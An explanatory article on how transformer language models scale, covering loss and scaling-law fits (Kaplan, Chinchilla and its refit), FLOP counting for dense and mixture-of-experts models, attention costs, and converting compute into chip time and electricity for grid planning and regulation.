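# How transformer models scale, and the compute and energy cost of each gain in accuracy

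## The quantities that link accuracy to electricity

Transformers are the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other general-purpose AI systems. When developers give them more adjustable numbers, more text and more computation, their errors fall along a smooth curve. The curve flattens, so each further gain takes a growing multiple of the computation that came before. Computation takes electricity, and a few multiplications and divisions convert a gain in accuracy into the electricity that power stations must supply for it. Most of the difficulty is in the units, because machine-learning researchers and electrical engineers use different ones, and several are easy to confuse with similar units.

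### What a transformer does

A transformer language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. To produce an answer, the software picks one token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token, so longer answers take more computation.

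Text passes through the model's stack of layers. Each layer has an "attention" mechanism, which, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of the input. The strengths of the connections in these layers are the model's parameters, or weights, and N is the number of them. In some newer designs, called mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only part of the network. The compute used then depends on the active parameters, the ones that process a given token, so the total parameter count can be misleading.

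Training sets the parameters. The model predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The training text contains D tokens. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses.

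Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for the research organisation Epoch AI, Nikita Ostrovsky (2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10²⁶ calculations and a chatbot reply at around 10¹⁴. By those figures, a trillion replies, or a thousand for each of a billion users, take as much arithmetic as one training run. The final run also understates the compute needed to develop a model, since Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much on experiments, dead ends and models that they never release.

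### Loss, accuracy and compute

Researchers measure how good a model is in two ways, of which loss is the more basic. Loss is calculated on text that the model did not see in training, using the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats, and the model's loss is the average over all tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one tenth gives 2.30. Lower is better, but the average can't reach zero because many different words could reasonably follow a phrase like "She opened the". The part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability is the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss. Loss also depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens, so comparing two models requires the same text, split the same way.

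Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model gets right. It is closer than loss to what users care about, but harder to work with. The scale stops at 100%, and its steps are unequal in difficulty. A rise from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while a rise from 98% to 99% removes half of them. Scores can also overstate a model's ability, for instance when the test questions were in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and usefulness in practice. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses "accuracy" to mean one divided by the loss, which does not change in the same way as a test score.

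A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The compute, C, is the total number of FLOP, and a common estimate for training is six FLOP per parameter per token. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Writers often use "FLOPS" for both, and only the context shows which one they mean. Some papers use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

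### Power laws and the axes that flatten them

A scaling law is a fitted formula that ties loss to parameters, data or compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the irreducible loss, A sets the scale and α is the scaling exponent. The second term, the reducible loss, follows a power law, so multiplying compute by a fixed factor shrinks it by a fixed factor, regardless of the starting point. The table uses invented round values (L∞ = 2 nats, A = 1 nat, α = 0.1) and gives compute in multiples of the first run.

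| Compute | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Extra compute per 0.01 nat gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | – |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.79 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 2.63 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 870 |

Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 21%. The last column shows what a small improvement requires, which rises more than twelvefold from each row to the next. A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.50 nats, which raises the typical probability given to the right token (a geometric mean) from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 12.

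Now plot the second column against the first on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Taking logarithms of the power law gives

log(L − L∞) = log A − α × log C

which is a straight line with slope −α. Nothing in the line bends as the price climbs, because each centimetre to the right stands for ten times as much compute as the centimetre before it. The steepness on the page is no help either. Forethought points out that the axes of the best-known charts, those of Kaplan and colleagues, run from corner to corner of the data. The vertical axis covers about half an order of magnitude, roughly a factor of three, while the horizontal one covers many. A reader has to look at the numbers along the axes.

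Charts of benchmark accuracy often use a logarithmic axis for compute and a linear one for accuracy. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If each tenfold increase in compute added ten percentage points, going from 20% to 80% would take a million times the compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) discusses a widely shared chart of scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, where OpenAI's o3 model scored far above its predecessor o1. In its high-compute setting, o3 had used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1 in its low one, but the logarithmic axis showed this as a modest step to the right, and many readers took the gap in scores for a few months' progress.

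Logarithmic axes are still the sensible choice for data that span so many orders of magnitude, and a large increase in compute and energy can be worthwhile if the gain is valuable enough. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the power law as a local description of experiments, with slopes that differ between regimes, so a line that was straight over the measured range may not stay straight beyond it.

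### Power, energy and capacity

In electricity, power and energy differ in the same way as FLOP/s and FLOP. Power is a rate, measured in watts. Energy is the total that accumulates over time, usually measured in watt-hours. *Measuring electricity*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. "Gigawatts per year" is therefore almost always a mistake for "gigawatt-hours per year", unless the writer means the rate of adding new capacity.

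The average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to EIA's *Energy use in homes*. That works out at 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady 1.2 kilowatts, and it gives a yardstick for each scale:

| Energy | Watt-hours | Household comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 watt-hour (Wh) | 1 | A 10-watt bulb for six minutes |
| 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 1,000 | One average US home for 50 minutes |
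| 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) | 1 million | One home for five weeks |
| 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh) | 1 billion | 95 homes for a year |
| 1 terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1 trillion | 95,000 homes for a year |

A single chatbot reply belongs in the first row, training runs further down the table, and countries' data centres in the last row.

Capacity is the most power that a piece of equipment can supply or draw. Consumption is the energy it really uses. EIA's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* makes the point with a one-megawatt generator: an hour at full output yields one megawatt-hour, an hour at half output yields half of one. The same holds for a building that draws power. A year has 8,760 hours, so

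annual energy in TWh = capacity in GW × 8.76 × average share of capacity in use

People tend to forget the last factor. *Large Load Economics* (2026), by the consultancy E3, defines a related measure, the load factor, as average load divided by peak load. The two measures differ because a site's peak load may never reach its capacity, which is the denominator of the last factor.

For data centres, the word "capacity" covers several different figures. A chip has a rated power, the most it can draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity that the world's AI chips need by multiplying the number sold by their rated power, and then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. This assumes that every chip runs at full power at once, so it gives an upper limit on consumption. A building has a nameplate capacity, the computing load it can serve, and a grid connection, which is usually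 larger. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, put average use of that connection at around 50%, but warn that good data on it are scarce. At that rate, a one-gigawatt connection supplies 4.4 TWh a year, half of what it would supply at full use. Consumption can also rise while the capacity needed stays the same, as in one of their scenarios, where the same servers are used more heavily.

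Household comparisons often don't show this step. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the US power industry's research institute, equates a data centre of 100 to 1,000 megawatts with 80,000 to 800,000 homes. That is 1.25 kilowatts per home, close to the average above. The comparison holds only if the data centre draws its full stated power all year, but EPRI says new sites take several years to fill and their actual peak is typically well below the stated maximum.

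### The order of estimation

With these quantities in hand, the estimate runs in four steps.

1. From accuracy to compute: state the gain, as a loss or as a score on a named benchmark, and use a scaling law to find the FLOP it takes.
2. From compute to chip time: divide the FLOP by the speed that a chip sustains, which is its maximum FLOP/s times its utilisation.
3. From chip time to energy: multiply the chip-hours by the power per chip, including its share of the servers around it and of the building's cooling.
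4. From energy to total demand: add up all the training runs, experiments and answers in a country or in the world.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a gain in accuracy takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and that a chip with a maximum of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustains 40% of it. The job needs 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, everything included, the energy is 1.04 GWh, roughly what a hundred American homes use in a year. A developer with 1,000 chips would finish in 29 days and draw 1.5 megawatts. A developer with 10,000 chips would finish in under three days and use the same energy, but would draw 15 megawatts and so need a grid connection ten times larger.

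Errors multiply from step to step. If three of the inputs are each 50% too high, the answer is about 3.4 times the true value. The middle steps are the most certain because engineers can measure chips and buildings. The first step depends on a fitted curve, and the last depends on how many people will use the models and for what. Most analysts who want a national total skip the first step. Smith and colleagues start with shipments of servers and chips, and EPRI starts with data centres that are under construction or planned. Their totals can be sound without any assumption about model accuracy, but without one they cannot show how much electricity a better model would use.

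### Who uses the estimates

Developers need the first two steps before a run begins. They must decide whether the expected gain justifies the run and how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text, which is the problem Kaplan and colleagues set out to solve. A wrong split is expensive for a leading system, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

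Grid planners need to know how many megawatts will be needed at a particular place and date so they can decide which lines and power plants to build. They have to decide early because a data centre can be running in two to three years, as the International Energy Agency (IEA) notes in *Energy demand from AI*, while the energy system around it takes longer to plan and build. They also have poor information. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes operators who request larger connections than they initially need, then fill their buildings with servers gradually. Planners who take these requests at face value may build too much, and other customers may have to pay for it, but discounting the requests too heavily leaves data centres waiting for power.

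Forecasters of AI progress use this whole sequence, often in reverse. They start with the power, chips or money that could be available in a given year, calculate how much compute that allows, and decide how far to extend a trend in capabilities before one of those supplies runs short.

Under the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* (2024), providers of general-purpose models must document the compute used in training, for example as a number of FLOP, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that does not know the energy figure may estimate it from the computational resources used, which is in effect steps two and three above. The European Commission has since consulted on how to measure energy use in training and inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the responses may inform an energy and emissions label for AI.

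## Counting the arithmetic in a transformer

Most of the compute for a training run or an answer can be estimated from two published figures, the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For long texts, the estimate also requires the context length, the amount of text the model uses to predict each token. Nearly all the arithmetic is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters, so the number of parameters gives a good estimate of the FLOP per token.

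### Where the parameters sit

Inside a transformer, each token is a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width, d. Each layer changes the list in two stages. In the attention stage, three tables of parameters (matrices) turn the list into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and averages their values, weighted by how well the keys match. A fourth matrix processes the result. Each matrix has d rows and d columns, so this stage has 4d² parameters.

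The feed-forward stage then works on each token separately. In the standard design one matrix widens the list to 4d numbers and another narrows it back to d, which takes 8d² parameters. A layer therefore has 12d² parameters, and the whole model has

N ≈ 12 × layers × d²

Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers, because the loss follows a cleaner trend without them. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 layers of width 12,288. The formula gives it 174 billion parameters, and the embeddings bring the total to the 175 billion that OpenAI announced.

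Newer models often have different proportions from those the formula assumes. The open 32B model described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 64 layers of width 5,120. The formula gives 20 billion parameters, but the model has 32.2 billion because its feed-forward stage is wider and has three matrices. A published parameter count is therefore more reliable than the formula. The two rules that follow work for any proportions.

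### From parameters to FLOP

When a list of numbers passes through a matrix, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass (one run through the model) therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token. For GPT-3 that is 348 billion FLOP per token, or 1.7 × 10¹⁴ for a 500-token answer.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. It involves two more multiplications of the same size for every matrix. One finds how the error depends on the matrix's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the matrix's input, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. The backward pass takes 4N FLOP, so training takes 6N per token, and for D tokens

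C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 174 billion × 300 billion, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Many other pairs of N and D have the same product, but they do not all reach the same loss.

### The extra cost of a long context

The 2N rule misses the comparison of queries with keys, which uses no parameters. A token at position t compares its query with t keys, at 2td FLOP per layer, and averages t values, at another 2td. The average token sits halfway through the context, so the average cost is 2 × context length × d per layer. This is the term that Kaplan and colleagues add to 2N. Dividing it by the 24d² FLOP that the layer's parameters take gives

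extra arithmetic from attention = context length ÷ 12d

For GPT-3's width, 12d is 147,456. With full attention in every layer, the extra would be:

| Context length (tokens) | Extra arithmetic per token, on top of 2N |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.4% |
| 8,192 | 5.6% |
| 131,072 | 89% |
| 1,048,576 | 711% |

GPT-3 could take only 2,048 tokens, so its developers could ignore attention when they counted FLOP. Several current models accept a million tokens. The attention arithmetic per token grows in proportion to the context length, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the total attention arithmetic. The last token needs twice the average amount, so a model of GPT-3's shape would need 2.8 times 2N FLOP to generate a token at the end of a 131,072-token text.

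### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Reading a prompt and writing a response take about the same arithmetic per token in most models, but they use the hardware differently. During the reading phase, called prefill, all the tokens are known in advance, so a chip can process them in parallel. It fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

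In the writing phase, called decode, each token depends on the one before. The chip must fetch every active parameter again for each new token and does only two FLOP with it, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle while it waits for memory. Operators reduce this idle time by answering many users in one batch, so that each fetched parameter is used for all of them. Epoch AI modelled writing speed for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and found that it falls roughly with the square root of parameter count and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. By that estimate, a model four times as large writes half as fast, and doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. Network delays between chips also limit the speed.

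Generating text would be far slower still without the key-value cache. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them instead of running the whole text through the model again for every new token. In a model of GPT-3's shape, each token adds 2 × layers × d numbers to the cache, or 4.7 megabytes at two bytes per number. A context of 131,072 tokens would fill 618 gigabytes, compared with 348 gigabytes for the model's parameters. Users with different texts need separate caches, so cache memory grows with the batch, whereas one fetch of the parameters serves the whole batch.

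Developers have worked on both problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a main cache of only 890 bytes per token, because layers share keys and values and store most of them at about four bits per number. The model also uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads and 16 billion when it writes, since most prompt tokens skip the upper half of the layers. If an agent reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 1,000, reading takes 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and writing takes 3.2 × 10¹³, excluding attention. Using 16 billion parameters for both phases would almost double the estimated total.

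### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward stage with many smaller networks called experts. In each layer a router, itself a small set of parameters, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. N in the 2N and 6ND rules is therefore the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. Memory must still hold all the experts, because the router may send the next token to any of them.

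*K2-Horizon* allows an unusually direct comparison because three of its models were trained on the same 21.9 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The 36B-A4B is a mixture of experts, and the other two are dense. In most of the 36B-A4B's layers, each token uses eight of 100 routed experts, plus one expert that every token uses. MMLU tests knowledge across many academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

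| | 3.7B dense | 36B-A4B mixture | 32B dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, without embeddings | 3.8 billion | 36.2 billion | 32.2 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 3.8 billion | 4.7 billion | 32.2 billion |
| Size of the released weights | 10 GB | 75 GB | 70 GB |
| Pre-training compute (6 × active × tokens) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 6.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU | 80.7% | 86.9% | 88.1% |
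| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 81.3% | 83.7% |

The 36B-A4B mixture comes within about two points of the dense 32B on both tests with a seventh of the compute. It scores six to eight points higher than the dense 3.7B with 24% more compute, but needs more than seven times the memory. Routing thus uses more memory to reduce arithmetic. The mixture also has an altered attention mechanism, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of routing in the feed-forward stage.

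The mixture also saves less arithmetic than the figure of one-seventh suggests. Routing does not reduce the work of comparing queries with keys, so attention makes up a larger share of the total. At the 8,192-token context used in pre-training, the attention term adds 35% to the arithmetic of the 36B-A4B and 13% to that of the dense 32B. The final matrix, which produces a probability for each of 250,624 possible tokens, adds another 14% and 4% respectively. With both included, the dense model takes about 5.5 times the arithmetic of the mixture, compared with 6.9 times by the simple rule.

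Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 79 billion total parameters. At a fixed number of FLOP, the predicted loss kept falling as the share of inactive parameters rose to 98.5%, the limit of their range. They then fixed the hardware instead, at four servers of NVIDIA B200 chips for five days. The sparsest models used the chips too inefficiently to complete the planned FLOP in that time. The best design was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest model's. Electricity use follows chip time more closely than it follows FLOP, so the fixed-hardware result is the better guide to energy.

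*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the losses. With more experts, the router has more to score, chips load more weights and exchange more data, and each expert may receive too few tokens to keep the arithmetic efficient. The practical limit has moved over time. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), researchers in 2022 saw the benefits drop sharply beyond 256 experts. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and 896 routed experts, of which each token uses 16. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights alone would fill the memory of 20 NVIDIA H200 chips.

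*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which extra experts mainly change the constants of a scaling law, not its exponents. Reaching any given loss then takes less compute, but the next improvement still requires the same multiple of compute. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared dense models with mixtures of up to 8.5 billion parameters and found that mixtures overfit more when training text repeats, meaning that they learn that text at the expense of performance on new text. If developers run short of fresh text, mixtures may lose some of their compute savings.

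### Sparse, linear and hybrid attention

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers of the larger model, V4-Pro, merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A small scoring network then picks the 1,024 most relevant entries, and the full calculation covers only those entries and the most recent 128 tokens. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries. At a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache, although it has more active parameters.

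In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, lengthening the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter. In a model of GPT-3's shape with full attention, the same change would multiply it by about 14. DeepSeek gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers, counting a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. Its percentages therefore reflect both fewer operations and the use of shorter numbers. They also don't measure quality at equal compute, because the models compared differ in size and training data as well as in attention.

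In linear attention, each layer stores a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache and updates it with every token, so the compute per token is the same at any context length. But a fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long text. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that linear attention performs about as well as full attention on most tasks but worse at retrieval, or finding particular items in the context.

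Many developers therefore build hybrids, with full attention in some layers and linear attention in the rest. Kimi K3 has 24 full-attention layers and 69 linear ones, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Only the full-attention layers add to the cache (*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, 2025), so Kimi K3's cache grows about a quarter as fast as it would with full attention in every layer.

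The most direct test of quality at equal compute is again in *Every Attention Matters*, which fitted curves of training loss against training FLOP. Hybrids reached a lower loss than pure full attention across the budgets tested, and a ratio of seven linear layers to one full layer did well at the larger budgets. This is good evidence that hybrids save training compute, but weaker evidence about long documents, because an average over all tokens can hide failures on the few that depend on retrieval. Theory also supports keeping some full attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that, on a task that applies a series of functions in order, even exponentially more linear layers add little to what the full-attention layers can do. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) warns that replacing critical layers may lower performance, so the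 choice of layers matters too.

### Common mistakes

The largest errors come from using total parameters where the rule requires active ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, which is 33 times too high and would put the model above a typical recent frontier run. Memory depends on total parameters, so using the active count would give an underestimate of 49 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, when the model needs 1,600.

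Counts of active parameters also follow different conventions. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 3.31 billion without the input embedding and 3.75 billion with it, a difference of 13%. The smaller figure is better for counting FLOP, because the model looks up rows of the input embedding instead of multiplying by it. Mistakenly using the training figure of 6N FLOP per token, instead of 2N, for generating an answer triples the estimate, and counting a multiplication and its addition as one operation halves it.

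6ND counts only the arithmetic that the model requires, but chips do more than that. The *K2-Horizon* team saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them. It also returned to earlier saved versions of the model when the loss jumped, and the longest rollback in its 7B run undid 22,124 of 1.1 million training steps. Sarkar and colleagues exclude recalculation from their definition of utilisation, so theirs is the right figure to use with 6ND. A utilisation figure that includes recalculation is higher, and using it with 6ND would underestimate the chip time.

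## Fitting a scaling law and pricing a lower loss

The rule C ≈ 6ND gives the compute for a training run, but not the model's final loss. To predict the loss, researchers train many small models with different numbers of parameters and tokens, fit a curve to their final losses and extend it to the compute budget of the model they want to build. The small runs use little compute by comparison. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to one set of 302 runs that took 5 × 10²² FLOP in total, or 0.05% of a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the curve must hold far beyond the range of the runs used to fit it.

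### The first laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each of parameters, tokens and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting it. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by 5%, and multiplying the compute by ten lowered it by 11%.

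They also found that the best model size grew with the compute budget C as C^0.73, while the number of tokens grew only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for about two years, building models of up to 530 billion parameters but training most of them on only about 300 billion tokens.

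Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formulas had to fail eventually, because the formulas had no term for irreducible loss. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. Beyond that point, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed for the small amount of training text. Recent frontier runs use roughly a hundred times that compute, but their developers have abandoned the split between model size and training data that produced the contradiction.

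### Chinchilla and the equal split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
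2. They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and located the bottom of each U-shaped curve of loss against size.
3. They fitted one formula to all the final losses.

The three estimates of the exponent for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, and ten times the compute allows roughly 3.2 times as many of each.

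DeepMind had already built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for the same compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It beat Gopher on nearly every test. Chinchilla used about 200 times the compute of the largest runs in the second method, so the prediction held over a long extrapolation. But the comparison involves only two large models, and the team also slightly changed the training algorithm and the tokenizer. The result is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but much weaker evidence that 20 tokens per parameter is exactly the right ratio.

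### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.88, the value before an adjustment lowered it to the published 0.73. They then corrected one feature at a time.

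| Setup, on the RefinedWeb text collection | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup, and small models needed extra tokens to complete it. Correcting the decay schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached an exponent of 0.50 without any decay.

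Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters, which make up a large share of a very small model but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models as small as Kaplan's, and left out the embeddings. The exponent came out at 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula implied about 0.5. The Kaplan and Chinchilla studies therefore describe much the same behaviour, and the equal split is the one to extrapolate.

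The same correction explains most of the gap between the compute exponents. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.050 to 0.057 for the total loss, whereas the Chinchilla formula gives 0.155 to 0.178 for the reducible loss. When Pearce and Song fitted a curve without an irreducible term to their artificial data, they got 0.066 to 0.069. An exponent is meaningful only with the formula it came from. Anyone who applies 0.05 to the reducible loss will vastly overestimate the compute needed to lower it.

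### Deriving the compute exponent

The formula from the third method of Hoffmann and colleagues is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. Their published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N), so that the loss depends only on N for a given budget. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

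α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best split, a 1% increase in parameters thus lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting these back into the formula, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The compute exponent, αβ/(α+β), is smaller than either α or β because the added compute is split between more parameters and more tokens. With α = 0.34, halving the parameter penalty takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times the parameters. With β = 0.28, halving the data penalty takes 11.9 times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 90, times the compute. The exponent is 0.15, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%. On the same hardware at the same efficiency, electricity use rises by the same multiple as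 compute.

### The refit and what it does to the price

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the third method without access to the original data. They read the position and colour of each point from the image file of a chart in the original paper, and recovered the size, compute and loss of 240 usable runs. The published formula fitted these points badly.

One cause was that the paper had rounded the coefficients. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting software had stopped too early, because the team averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors confirmed that mistake, which also explains why the published uncertainty was so small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training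 runs.

The table compares the unrounded original fit with the refit. The lower rows apply each fit to Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP.

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Compute exponent | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
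| Compute to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Best model at Chinchilla's budget | 41 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Reducible loss of that model | 0.224 nats | 0.157 nats |
| Compute to lower its loss by 0.05 nats | 5.1 times | 8.6 times |
| Compute to lower its loss by 0.1 nats | 45 times | 300 times |

The refit brings the original paper's third method into line with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the original fit implied about 70 tokens of training text per parameter, far more than the other methods did. The refit gives about 20, which also matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

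The refit's effect on the compute required depends on how the gain is stated. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute instead of 88, because the exponent is larger. But a fixed gain in nats takes more compute, because the refit has a higher irreducible loss and so leaves less loss to remove. A gain of 0.1 nats is almost two-thirds of what remains, and the compute required for it differs more than sixfold between the two fits, even though they use nearly the same experiments.

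The refit is uncertain too. Its exponents have standard errors of about 0.02, and moving both up or down by that amount changes the compute needed to halve the reducible loss to between 40 and 61 times the original. The standard error of E is 0.03 nats, about a fifth of the reducible loss at Chinchilla's budget. All of these figures also depend on the text, tokenizer and methods DeepMind used in 2022. Better methods have since lowered the compute needed for a given loss, so the multiples are more useful today than the absolute values. Whether multiples of this size make further scaling unaffordable is a separate dispute, which depends on prices and efficiency as well as the exponents.

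### When fresh text runs out

The formula assumes that a developer can always get more text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' table of compute-optimal runs, a model with one trillion parameters needs 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 21 trillion tokens, while a model with ten trillion needs 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion tokens. Training on 21 trillion tokens is within current practice, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion, but 216 trillion is more than six times what DeepSeek-V4-Pro used.

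If the supply of text stopped growing, the data penalty would stop falling. In the refit, this penalty makes up 49% of the reducible loss at the best split, so a developer who could add parameters but no text could remove at most 51% of the reducible loss, even with an infinitely large model. How soon this limit matters depends on how strictly developers filter their text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, note that good text is scarce even though raw text is abundant, and that the shortage is worse in mathematics, code and languages with little written material.

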